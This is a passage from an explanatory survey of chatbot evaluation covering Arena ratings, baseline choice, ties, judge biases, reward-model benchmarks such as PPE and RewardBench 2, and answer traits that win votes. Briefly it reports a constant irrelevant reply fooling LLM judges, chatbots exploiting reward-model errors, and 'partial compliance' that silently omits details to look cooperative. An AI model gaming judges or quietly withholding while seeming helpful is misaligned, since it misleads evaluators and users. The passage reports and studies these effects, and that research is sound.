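A baseline can also be too strong to rank other systems accurately. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) used each of 22 models in turn as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard's second version. They compared each ranking with the one the same judge produced when every model was compared with every other. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, their reported correlations imply that using Google's mid-strength Gemma 3 27B as the baseline put 5 of the 231 pairs of models in a different order from the full comparison. For OpenAI's o3, the strongest of the 22, the figure is 21, the most for any baseline.

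When o3 was the baseline, it beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts couldn't help distinguish between the other models. Don-Yehiya and colleagues call a prompt informative about two models if they get different verdicts against the baseline. Averaged over all pairs of models, 45% of prompts were informative with o3 as the baseline and 61% with the smaller o3-mini, the best baseline by this measure.

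The number of informative prompts limits which differences a benchmark can detect. If one model does better than another on 55% of informative prompts, the researchers calculate that a test needs 617 such prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That means about 1,010 prompts in total with o3-mini as the baseline and 1,370 with o3, but Arena-Hard has only 750. If the model does better on 60%, the totals fall to about 250 and 340. Arena-Hard can therefore separate models that differ clearly, but it is too small for the close comparisons that developers often care about.

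The baseline mattered about as much as the judge. Switching from the worst of five judges to the best raised the correlation with Arena's human ranking by 0.18, and switching from the worst baseline to the best raised it by 0.18 to 0.31, depending on the judge. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend a baseline of middling strength relative to the systems being tested, or comparing all pairs directly if there are three systems or fewer. But even a perfect baseline can only reproduce the judge's own ranking, and the five judges' full rankings correlated with Arena's at only 0.33 to 0.51.

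### Ratings from many opponents

Arena compares each system with many different opponents instead of a baseline. It fits a Bradley–Terry model, which finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable. With these ratings, each system's total expected wins against the opponents it met equal its actual wins. A system that wins 60% of its battles against strong opponents therefore gets a higher rating than one that wins 60% against weak opponents.

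Leaderboards usually put these ratings on a scale borrowed from chess. As *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of votes on the French comparison site Compar:IA, explains, a gap of 400 points on this scale means tenfold odds of winning. If R is a system's rating, the expected win rate is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400)).

For a 100-point lead this is 1 / (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or 64%.

| Rating lead | Expected win rate |
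|---|---|
| 7 points | 51% |
| 50 points | 57% |
| 100 points | 64% |
| 200 points | 76% |
| 400 points | 91% |

The first row shows the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon, the top two models in Arena's November 2026 ranking. Even if that gap were measured exactly, users would prefer the second-placed model's answer almost half the time.

### Ties and answer order

More than a third of Arena votes are for neither side. In the data that Chen and colleagues analyzed, 18.7% were ties and nearly as many were "both are bad". The basic Bradley–Terry model doesn't allow for ties, so a leaderboard needs a rule for counting them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* that Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side.

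The rule for counting ties can change a rating a lot. Suppose one system wins 45 of 100 battles against another, loses 25 and ties 30. If the leaderboard counts ties as half wins, the system has a 60% win rate and leads by 70 points. If the leaderboard ignores ties, the system has won 45 of 70 battles, or 64%, and leads by 102 points. In 1970, the statistician Roger Davidson published a more elaborate model that treats a tie as a third outcome with its own probability.

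The order of the answers can also influence the verdict. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) had LLM judges compare sets of three models pair by pair, then swapped the order of the answers in each pair. With GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge, swapping changed at least one of the three verdicts on over 96% of prompts. GPT-4 Turbo was much more consistent. AlpacaEval randomizes the order so that no system benefits on average, but individual verdicts can still depend on it. Xu and colleagues judged every pair in both orders and averaged the results, which requires twice as many judgments.

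People have this bias too, at least in some settings. In March 2026, Arena began turning one in ten of its ordinary chats into battles. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left. They also favoured models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Arena corrected for both biases by adding terms to the fit. For the left-hand bias, the idea is

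log-odds(left wins) = s_left − s_right + b,

where b is the advantage of being on the left. If b were 0.2, two equally good models would win 55% of the time on the left and 45% on the right. Because the fit estimates b together with the scores, a model doesn't get a higher rating just for appearing on the left more often.

### How certain is a rank?

Leaderboards have often estimated the uncertainty of a rating with the bootstrap. The operator draws a new set of votes at random from the old set, allowing repeats, and refits all the ratings. After many rounds, the middle 95% of a system's ratings is its 95% confidence interval. *Arena-Rank*, the leaderboard code LMArena released in December 2025, calculates the intervals with a formula instead, which helped make it more than 30 times as fast as the old version.

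Arena also turns the intervals into a range of possible ranks for each system. A system's best possible rank is one plus the number of systems whose lower bound is above its upper bound. Its worst is one plus the number of other systems whose upper bound is above its lower bound. In a sample of ten systems that LMArena published with its code, xAI's Grok 4 came third, with a rating of 1093 and an interval from 1078 to 1108, but its rank could be anything from second to eighth.

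Intervals show how much ratings would vary with a different random sample of votes. Huang and colleagues instead searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change the leader. Trying every set would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affected the gap between two systems, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. In an Arena dataset of 57,477 votes, removing two swapped the top two systems, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the second-placed version had lost to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets like these lower a rating sharply because the fitted ratings predict an almost certain win.

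Removing two votes at random would hardly ever change the leader, and the top two were nearly level to begin with. The problem is not limited to chatbots. When Huang and colleagues ran the same test on professional basketball results, removing 17 of 109,892 games was enough to change the top team. Ranks based on bootstrap intervals were also sensitive. In some datasets, removing a small share of the votes meant that a sole leader was no longer alone in first place.

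Huang and colleagues found that MT-bench's ranking was the most robust of those they tested. Changing its top model required removing 92 of 3,355 votes. They suggest this is because experts compared the answers and the 80 questions were carefully written. Another likely reason is that MT-bench ranks only six models, so the top two are less likely to be close.

### Preferences that go round in circles

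A single scale cannot represent circular preferences, which can arise even if every voter is consistent. Suppose a third of voters rank three systems in the order A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) suggests that a similar mixture of orderings may explain why language models make circular choices.

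In this example, the Bradley–Terry fit gives all three systems the same rating and predicts a 50% win rate for every pair. Comparing systems only against a baseline gives a worse result. With C as the baseline, B wins 67% of the time and A wins 33%, so B looks far stronger than A, even though A beats B two times in three.

Real results are much less circular. Xu and colleagues compared 20 models in every pairing, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, and found no cycle in the overall win rates. But in four groups of three models, GPT-4 Turbo gave circular verdicts on 4% to 8% of individual prompts, most often when all three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5 Turbo did so on 21% to 23%.

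The overall win rates still didn't quite fit a single scale. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were level, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4 Turbo should also have beaten Claude 68% of the time, but it won 72%. Such small discrepancies matter when models are close. When each of the 20 models served in turn as the baseline, only 20% kept the same rank throughout. Fitting ratings to the full tournament instead brought the ranking a little closer to Arena's, with a rank correlation of 96.4% against 95.0% for AlpacaEval, with both rankings adjusted for length.

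Human votes show a similar pattern. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) found that in an early set of Arena votes, GPT-4 beat every other selected model head to head, but the votes did not fit a complete ordering of the models. Votes can therefore identify a best system without consistently ranking the rest. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) tests 15,001 Arena votes for circular patterns and warns that such patterns may come from pooling votes across different prompts and voters, as in the three-system example.

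### Close relatives

Ratings can also mislead when a new model is compared with its predecessor. Giving each system one rating implies that the gap between two ratings determines how often one system beats the other, however similar they are. Choice theorists have known since 1960 that this can fail for near-copies. For example, the long answer B about rice and a corrected copy without the advice to stir the pot might do about equally well against the short answer A, because that choice is partly a matter of taste. But when voters compare B with the corrected copy, the stirring tip is the only difference, and almost everyone who notices it will choose the copy.

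Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested this on 1.8 million Arena votes from 2023 and 2024. They added a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

log-odds(A beats B) = k(s_A − s_B).

They set k to 1 for unrelated models and estimated it for three kinds of related models. A larger k means votes between two models are more decisive than their scores imply. In the earlier example, A's odds of beating B are 1.56, so the log-odds are ln(1.56), or 0.44, and the win rate is 61%. If A and B are versions of the same model, k is 1.37, which raises the log-odds to 0.61 and the expected win rate to 65%.

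| Relation between the two models | k, ignoring ties | 61% becomes | k, ties as half wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 1.37 | 65% | 1.19 |
| Sizes within one generation | 1.26 | 64% | 1.10 |
| Other models from one company | 1.12 | 62% | 1.06 |

The 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 beat the 8-billion-parameter version in 64.7% of their 7,797 decisive battles, while their results against other models implied a win rate of 60.3%.

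The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. The data include only 17 pairs of versions, and the 95% interval for their multiplier runs from 1.20 to 1.76. The effect also shrinks under Arena's own rule for ties (last column of the table), because versions of one model tie more often than unrelated models do (44% of votes against 35%), and counting ties as half wins pulls their win rates towards 50%. In a smaller set of votes from 2025, the multipliers ranged from 1.15 to 1.24. Votes were more decisive between models whose answers had similar wording, which fits the near-copy explanation. But Bakshi and colleagues can't rule out that voters differ in how much they like traits that related models share.

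Correcting for the effect barely changed the leaderboard. About 89% of votes were between unrelated models, so ratings moved by 2.2 points on average and 8 at most, and no two related models swapped places. The correction matters more to a developer who wants to know how much better a new version is than the old one. In simulations, estimates from battles with other systems stayed about 2.5 percentage points off, no matter how many votes there were. About 260 direct votes between the two versions gave a typical error of 3 percentage points, and more votes would reduce it further.

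Reward models use the same formula, and developers often train them on pairs of answers from one chatbot, which are about as closely related as answers can be. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that reward models have the same fault, but only as a hypothesis. The error may not carry over, because a leaderboard rates a system across all prompts, while a reward model scores one answer to one prompt. When Bakshi and colleagues checked human choices between summaries, they found a multiplier of 1.17 for pairs written by the same model, but they did not find the effect in the training data alone.

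### When a model picks the winner

If the judge is a model, a win rate measures how often that model prefers a system's answers. Random errors only pull win rates towards 50%, as careless votes do. If a judge picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, whichever system wrote it, a true win rate of 70% is measured as 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62%. A judge that consistently favours the way one system writes is a bigger problem, because adding prompts makes the win rate more precise without correcting it.

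One such bias is towards the judge's own writing. Arena reported in September 2026 that LLM judges prefer their own responses 70% more often than people do. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline, so self-preference would lower every other system's win rate.

In 2024, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* showed that a judge could be made to favor irrelevant replies. The researchers designed a single reply unrelated to the instructions and submitted it for every prompt. It had a win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval, even after the benchmark's correction for length, and a score of 83.0 on Arena-Hard-Auto, both high enough for the top of the rankings.

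Judges have improved a lot since then, so those figures are weak evidence of how easily the same trick would fool a current one. Developers also have alternatives to a general-purpose judge, such as AutoEval, which Arena introduced in July 2026 and which uses a reward model trained on millions of Arena's own votes. The system being tested answers prompts from real battles, and the reward model scores its answers against those of other systems. Arena converts the score differences into votes, then fits ratings in its usual way to these and people's votes on the other systems.

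Arena tested AutoEval on models released after the reward model's training data ended. The rank correlation with live results was above 0.98, and AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their ratings differed by over 10 points. That is impressive, since a 10-point lead means an expected win rate of only 51.4%. But the test used ordinary new models, so it is weak evidence of how well AutoEval judges answers written to exploit the reward model. Arena labels the scores as AutoEval results and updates them once enough people have voted.

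## How well do reward models predict people's votes?

AutoEval can rank new systems in almost the same order as Arena's voters do, but its reward model may not reliably predict which answer a particular voter will choose. Predicting single votes is much harder than ranking systems. It also matters more in training, where the reward model is used to compare individual answers. Researchers test this ability by setting aside votes that should not have been in the model's training data and counting how often the model gives the higher score to the answer the voter chose.

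### Single votes and whole rankings

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced a benchmark called Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE). Its main part is a set of 16,038 Arena votes by 6,120 people, with prompts in more than 120 languages. The votes compare answers from 20 chatbots, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus. Frick and colleagues chose chatbots already trained with human feedback because they expected those answers to be harder for reward models to judge. They excluded ties when calculating accuracy, so random guessing would score 50%.

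The best of the 13 reward models, Athene-RM-70B, picked the voter's choice in 66.6% of pairs, and an ensemble of LLM judges did so in 68.6%. Always picking the longer answer would have scored 59.8%, and five of the reward models did worse. These systems are now outdated, but the benchmark is still useful for what it shows about measuring reward models.

Frick and colleagues also had each reward model rank the 20 chatbots and compared the result with the voters' ranking. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Athene-RM-70B reached 0.93 and the ensemble 0.97. Of the reward models, Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest rank correlation, 0.95, but the lowest accuracy, picking the voter's choice only 56.6% of the time.

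Both results can be true because voters often choose the weaker system's answer. Suppose people prefer system A to system B 60% of the time. A predictor that knows only which system wrote which answer can do no better than pick A every time. It will be right about 60% of the votes, yet it will rank the two systems correctly. If it picked the higher-ranked system in every pairing of the 20 chatbots, it would reproduce the voters' ranking perfectly while wrongly predicting every vote for the lower-ranked system.

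A reward model scores each answer, so it can predict some of the votes for the system that usually loses. But it can rank systems correctly without predicting those votes well. If voters choose system A 60% of the time, and the model agrees with them 65% of the time whichever system they choose, it scores A's answer higher in 0.6 × 0.65 + 0.4 × 0.35 = 53% of pairs. This puts A ahead about 97% of the time over 1,000 pairs, and practically always over 10,000. Each chatbot in PPE appears in about 1,600 pairs.

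Errors average out like this only if they don't favour particular chatbots. Picking the longer answer gives a rank correlation of 0.34, because it favours every chatbot that writes long answers. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B made more mistakes than the length rule, but they must have been spread more evenly across the 20 chatbots.

In *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, a blog post about the benchmark, Frick and colleagues suggest that accuracy may suit developers who want a reward model for training, while rank correlation may suit those who want one for comparing chatbots.

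### How often do people agree with each other?

No reward model could predict every vote, because votes depend partly on who happens to be voting. An accuracy of 67% should therefore be judged against the highest achievable accuracy rather than 100%. Researchers can't estimate that maximum from Arena's votes alone, because only one visitor votes on each pair. They have to show the same pair to several people.

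If a share p of people prefer answer A, two people chosen at random agree with probability

a = p² + (1 − p)².

The best possible predictor picks the more popular answer, so if a share p of people prefer that answer, the predictor matches a random person's vote with probability p. When p is 0.7, it matches a random person's vote 70% of the time, while two random people agree with each other 58% of the time. A reward model can therefore match people's votes more often than people match each other's, even if it has no information that they lack.

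Some pairs divide people more than others. If people agree on a share *a* of pairs overall, the ceiling on accuracy lies between *a* and (1 + √(2*a* − 1))/2. It equals *a* if people are unanimous about some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and reaches the upper limit if every pair splits people in the same proportion.

In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), two people choosing the more persuasive of two arguments agreed only 56% of the time. By the formula, the best possible accuracy at predicting one person's choice is between 56% and 67%. An LLM judge still agreed with the majority 72% of the time, which is possible because a majority is less noisy than a single vote. If every pair split people 67 to 33, a perfect predictor would match one person's vote 67% of the time and the majority of three people about 75% of the time. Tests that use majority labels therefore tend to give higher accuracies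 than PPE, which uses single votes.

People agreed more in *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026), where three raters judged each of 400 pairs of responses in dementia-care dialogues. Their agreement had a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Preferences derived from an LLM judge's quality scores matched the raters' majority choice on 81.3% of pairs. Neither study used Arena's prompts, so both are only rough guides to its ceiling. If two Arena voters would agree on 65% of PPE's pairs, the ceiling would be between 65% and 77%, and the 2024 judges could have been close to it or well below it.

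Careless votes further reduce the accuracy a reward model can reach. *RSI Arena* (2026) describes an arena that ran for four days, online and at a conference on language models. The organisers discarded 394 of the 1,685 votes (23%) because they failed checks such as whether the voter had had time to read both answers. If 23% of votes were coin flips, a predictor that matched 75% of careful votes would match only 69% of all votes. In a second arena run by the same researchers, only 9% of votes failed, so the amount of noise can vary a lot even between similar sites.

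Reward models also predict people's scores least well where people disagree most. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compares reward models' scores with people's scores on 500 answer pairs. For the reward model INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B, the correlation was 0.25 on the full set and 0.11 on the 325 pairs that divided people most. Some of this drop is unavoidable, since there is no shared preference to predict when people are evenly split.

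### Does predicting votes lead to a better chatbot?

Developers care about accuracy mainly because they hope a more accurate reward model will produce a better chatbot. Frick and colleagues tested this by training the same chatbot with nine different reward models and letting Arena's visitors judge the results.

The researchers started with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 8,000 prompts, of which 7,000 came from Arena and the rest from tests of knowledge and mathematics. The chatbot wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and each reward model scored all 16. The highest-scoring answer became the preferred one in a pair. For the other answer in each pair, the researchers picked one of the remaining ranks at random and used the same rank for every reward model. They then trained a copy of the chatbot on each reward model's 8,000 pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that makes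 the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other one. The nine copies differed only in which reward model's scores were used to build the pairs.

In September 2024, the nine copies and three unmodified Llama models were on Arena for six days, paired only with each other. Visitors cast 12,190 votes, an average of about 2,030 battles per model.

| Reward model used | Accuracy on PPE votes | Rank correlation | Rating after training |
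|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 1209 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 0.89 | 1189 |
| None (original chatbot) | – | – | 1178 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 1176 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 1173 |
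| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |

The best copy gained 38 points, so visitors should prefer it to the original about 55% of the time. It came within 12 points of the unmodified 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. Four of the nine copies rated slightly below the original. Each rating has a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so those four may be no worse than the original, but there is no sign that the training helped them.

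Accuracy on single votes predicted these results fairly well, with a correlation of 0.71 with the final rating across the nine reward models. How closely a reward model's ranking of chatbots matched the voters' ranking had almost no correlation with the final rating (−0.05). Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B ranked chatbots best but produced one of the worst copies. This makes sense because the reward model had to choose among 16 answers by one chatbot during training, so being good at telling a strong chatbot from a weak one didn't help.

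Frick and colleagues split the PPE votes into categories such as coding, mathematics and easy prompts. Accuracy predicted the final ratings best, with a correlation of 0.80, when they scored each reward model by its weaker categories rather than its average. They suggest that a chatbot can exploit any area where the reward model is inaccurate, which is called over-optimisation.

However, these correlations are based on only nine results. The 95% interval for the correlation of 0.71 runs from about 0.1 to 0.9, and the one for −0.05 runs from about −0.7 to 0.6. These intervals overlap, so the experiment can't firmly establish that accuracy is the better guide. The 0.71 also depends heavily on the two Athene reward models, which some of PPE's authors helped to develop. Without them, the correlation between accuracy and the final rating falls to 0.28.

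Frick and colleagues point out that they used one base model and one training method, DPO. DPO trains on a fixed set of answers, whereas other methods keep generating and scoring new ones, which gives the chatbot more chances to exploit the reward model's mistakes. The experiment also used mostly Arena prompts in training and measured success by Arena votes, so it is better evidence that a reward model's accuracy in predicting Arena votes helps a chatbot win those votes than that it makes the chatbot more useful.

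### Tests based on correct answers

Some benchmarks avoid the noise in votes by using questions whose answers researchers can check. The second part of PPE does this with 2,555 prompts from five established tests of knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and following instructions. For each prompt, one chatbot wrote 32 answers. Frick and colleagues dropped prompts that the chatbot nearly always got right or wrong, then had the reward models choose between a correct and an incorrect answer from the same chatbot.

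Athene-RM-70B also came first at recognising correct answers, with 69%, just ahead of Claude 3.5 as an LLM judge with 68%. Even Athene scored only 59% on the science questions, against 79% on mathematics. The length rule scored 46%, so longer answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B did worse than the length rule on votes but came third on correctness, with 64%, so the two tasks evidently require somewhat different skills. Accuracy on votes predicted the trained chatbots' ratings better than accuracy on correctness did. When Frick and colleagues adjusted those ratings for length and formatting, the link with accuracy on votes weakened slightly and the link with correctness did not change.

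RewardBench, published earlier in 2024, was the most widely used benchmark at the time. It has 2,985 prompts and hand-checked labels. Many of its pairs come from existing benchmarks, and some contrast working code with buggy code. Among the nine reward models in the training experiment, higher RewardBench scores correlated with lower final ratings. This may be because developers tuned their reward models to the benchmark, or because its pairs were too unlike the answers a chatbot produces in training.

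*RewardBench 2*, a harder successor from 2025, has 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots. In most of the test, a reward model has to pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower than on the original. The best, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1% overall but scored only 66.3% on prompts with a precise instruction, such as avoiding the letter "u".

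One part of the benchmark tests whether a reward model arbitrarily favours some correct answers over others. For example, if a user asks for a colour of the rainbow, red and green are both correct. A reward model does well if it scores every correct colour above every wrong answer, and if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the gaps among the correct colours. If it scored red far above the other colours, a chatbot trained on its scores might learn to say red every time.

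Scores on RewardBench 2 are a good guide for developers who use a reward model to choose among finished answers. The researchers had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers on seven tests of chatbots, and the results correlated with the benchmark scores at 0.87. The scores were a much poorer guide to how well a reward model works in training. The researchers trained a chatbot with each of 17 reward models, using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method. When the reward model came from the same family as the chatbot and had learned from similar prompts, any score between 49.8 and 68.5 led to roughly the same result. Reward models from another family often brought no improvement, even when their scores were high.

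For the same 17 reward models, scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.89 with accuracy on PPE's Arena votes. But the researchers had trained all 17 themselves and picked them to cover a wide range of scores, and almost any two sensible tests will rank very good reward models above very bad ones. The correlation is therefore weaker evidence that a test of correctness can replace a test on votes when choosing between two strong models.

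### Newer Arena votes

A more recent test shows how much results on the two kinds of benchmark can differ. *DualEval* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested two reward models on Arena votes with a clear winner. One was Arena's own, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on over five million human preference pairs. The other was Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public model that scores 78.4% on RewardBench 2, higher than Claude Opus 4 as a judge.

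| Type of prompt | Votes | Arena's reward model | Public reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other specialist knowledge | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |

Over all 891 votes, Arena's reward model predicted 75% correctly and the public one 62%. The samples are small, and the six-point gap on specialist knowledge could be chance, but the gaps on everyday and coding prompts are too large to be chance. On everyday prompts, the public reward model did only slightly better than the 56.1% that Rosset and colleagues measured for a Stack Exchange reward model on an older set of machine-written answers.

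Li and colleagues also used both reward models to rank 18 chatbots by scoring their answers to the same 200 to 300 prompts in each of the three specialist areas. The rankings from Arena's reward model had correlations of 0.85 to 0.87 with Arena's public leaderboards. The rankings from the public reward model had correlations of 0.54 for mathematics, 0.51 for coding and 0.25 for other specialist knowledge. In PPE, a reward model with 57% accuracy could still rank chatbots almost perfectly. The public reward model's errors didn't cancel out here, so it must have consistently overrated some chatbots and underrated others.

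The five million preference pairs may well explain the difference, but Arena's reward model is also four times as large, and the study did not separate the two effects. Several of the researchers work at Arena, which has not released the reward model, so others can't repeat the test. The rise from PPE's 67% to 75% doesn't measure progress, because the prompts and chatbots differ, and the newer votes may be easier to predict. The 87.5% on mathematics suggests that the type of prompt matters a great deal, probably because voters agree more when one answer is plainly wrong.

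### Questions from a working product

Arena's visitors come partly to compare chatbots, so their prompts may differ from what people ask a chatbot in ordinary use. *Open Rubric System* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 real queries from the logs of a product at Alibaba, half of them questions and half writing tasks. Two models answered each query, and annotators chose the better answer. The users who wrote the queries did not take part, so the labels show what a careful outsider would prefer.

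The researchers were mainly testing their own system, OpenRS, in which an ordinary language model judges answers using written guidelines. The judge first lists the differences between two answers. It then writes criteria for that pair, gives each criterion a weight w, and scores the pair on it with a number v from −2 to 2. The verdict is the weighted average, Σwv / Σw. For the two rice answers, the judge might give accuracy a weight of 3 and a score of 2, favouring the short answer, and thoroughness a weight of 1 and a score of −2, favouring the other. The average is (6 − 2)/4 = 1, so the short answer wins.

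| Judge or reward model | RewardBench 2 | PPE, Chinese votes | Product questions | Product writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenRS with Qwen3-235B | 90.7% | 82.3% | 74.4% | 82.9% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1% | 79.6% | 64.0% | 76.3% |
| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 56.3% | 69.4% | 67.8% | 60.3% |
| LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 72.5% | 43.3% | 59.1% | 29.7% |

A high score on RewardBench 2 did not guarantee success with these queries. The Skywork reward model beat InternLM2-20B-Reward by 28 points on the benchmark but did slightly worse on the product's questions. LDL-Reward-Gemma-2-27B did reasonably well on the benchmark but agreed with annotators on only 29.7% of the writing pairs. That is far below chance, so its errors there can't be random.

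The figures for OpenRS look better than they should. It compares every pair in both orders and returns "same" if the two verdicts conflict, which happened on 20.1% of the PPE pairs. If Jia and colleagues had counted those as errors, OpenRS could not have scored above 79.9%, but they report 82.3%, so they must have left these pairs out or given partial credit for them. If they left them out, OpenRS picked the voter's choice in only about 66% of all pairs. A reward model, by contrast, has to pick a response in nearly every pair, including those that are close to a coin flip. Jia and colleagues also describe the tests on product queries as unfinished and draw no conclusions from them yet.

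The PPE column may also leave out some votes. Jia and colleagues marked those they considered obvious errors, after checking them with several LLM judges and human reviewers. If they excluded the marked votes, the rest will agree better with LLM judges, whether or not the excluded voters had made a mistake. This might help explain why Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, the public reward model that scored 59.6% on everyday prompts in DualEval, reached 76.4% here. The language and the chatbots also differ, and PPE's votes have been public since 2024, so newer reward models may have seen some of them in training. Developers who want to know how well a reward model predicts their own users' choices would do better to collect a few hundred new votes from those users.

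## Which traits of an answer win votes, and can ratings be corrected for style?

A reward model can predict many votes without its developers knowing which traits it has learned to reward. In the rice example, answer B is longer than answer A, has more formatting and sounds friendlier, so one vote for B doesn't show which difference mattered. Thousands of votes on other pairs can show which traits winning answers tend to share, and a leaderboard's operators can then try to remove the effect of traits that have little to do with quality.

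### Length, formatting and tone

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, had a language model read pairs of answers and pick the one that showed a given trait more, such as confidence or formatting. They then compared these picks with people's votes. Their measure, called strength, works out as

strength = (2p − 1) × r,

where r is the share of pairs in which one answer shows the trait more, and p is the share of those pairs in which people voted for that answer. If one answer has more formatting in 60% of pairs, and people choose it in 64% of those, the strength is 0.28 × 0.6 = 0.17. A strength of 0 means the trait doesn't help to predict votes.

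In 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from mid-2024, formatting was the trait most strongly associated with winning votes (strength 0.17), followed by wordiness (0.16), factual correctness (0.11), examples (0.10) and confidence (0.10). Voters tended to reject answers that were concise (−0.09), evasive (−0.07) or more open about uncertainty (−0.05). The figure for correctness is the least reliable, because a language model judged which answer was more correct and may have mistaken confidence for accuracy.

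The researchers also analysed PRISM, a set of about 8,000 conversations on controversial and value-laden topics. Like Arena's voters, its annotators liked wordy, confident and correct answers, but they preferred more polite and less casual language.

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for traits without choosing them in advance. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, to summarise the difference between two answers using about four of 32 possible features. A language model described each feature in words, and a regression estimated how much each one changed an answer's chance of winning at a given length. The researchers tried to leave out questions with a correct answer, such as mathematics, so their results are mostly about taste.

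| Dataset | Trait of the answer | Change in win rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 |
| Reddit | Definite answer without qualifications | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | −14 |
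| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Practical steps instead of advice about mindset | +17 |

The Reddit rows come from the Stanford dataset. HH-RLHF records the choices of crowdworkers for Anthropic, and Community Alignment records those of annotators in five countries. Direct answers and structured formatting did well in every dataset, but most other preferences varied between datasets. For example, flippant jokes helped an answer on Reddit and Arena but hurt it in HH-RLHF. Many developers mix these datasets, and so train their reward models on contradictory votes.

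Traits that predict votes don't always reflect what people value. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability lost 34 points, although three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. When Movva and colleagues read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions. A reward model could still learn to give such answers lower scores even where sustainability is relevant.

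### Refusals

Refusing had the largest effect of any trait in the Arena data. In the pairs where the refusal feature was strongest, Movva and colleagues found that one answer correctly refused a toxic request while the other often complied, and voters overwhelmingly chose the less safe answer.

A reward model trained on these votes learned the same preference. It picked the right answer on only 8.9% of the safety questions in RewardBench 2, where guessing would score 25%. After the researchers reversed the labels on 1,000 of the strongest refusal pairs, it scored 46.2%, with no clear loss on other subjects. Reversing such labels also moved 16 of 30 models on the leaderboard by at least 50 rating points, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. But the new labels record the developer's view of what a chatbot should do, so a rating based on them no longer measures only what voters prefer.

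Arena's votes mostly compare refusing with complying, so they show little about which kind of refusal users mind least. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let Them Down Easy!* with 480 people in the United States. Each participant rated prewritten replies to eight requests, each with an invented motive that was either harmless or malicious. Some replies refused flatly, some gave a reason for refusing, and some offered a safer topic. Others, which the researchers call partial compliance, gave general information but left out the details needed to act on it, without mentioning the omission. The rest answered in full.

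Participants liked full answers best, even when their assigned motive was malicious, and they preferred partial compliance to the other kinds of refusal. Partial compliance lowered their ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again less than half as much as a flat refusal did. But six reward models and judges that scored the same five kinds of reply often ranked partial compliance last among the refusals. When the prompt included a malicious motive, several of them ranked the flat refusal above every other reply.

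The reward models may not be at fault for this mismatch. Participants were playing a role and rated each reply right after reading it, so they had no reason to notice later that the useful part was missing. The researchers say partial compliance creates an illusion of cooperation. A developer might reasonably prefer an honest refusal, even if users like it less.

### Agreement and flattery

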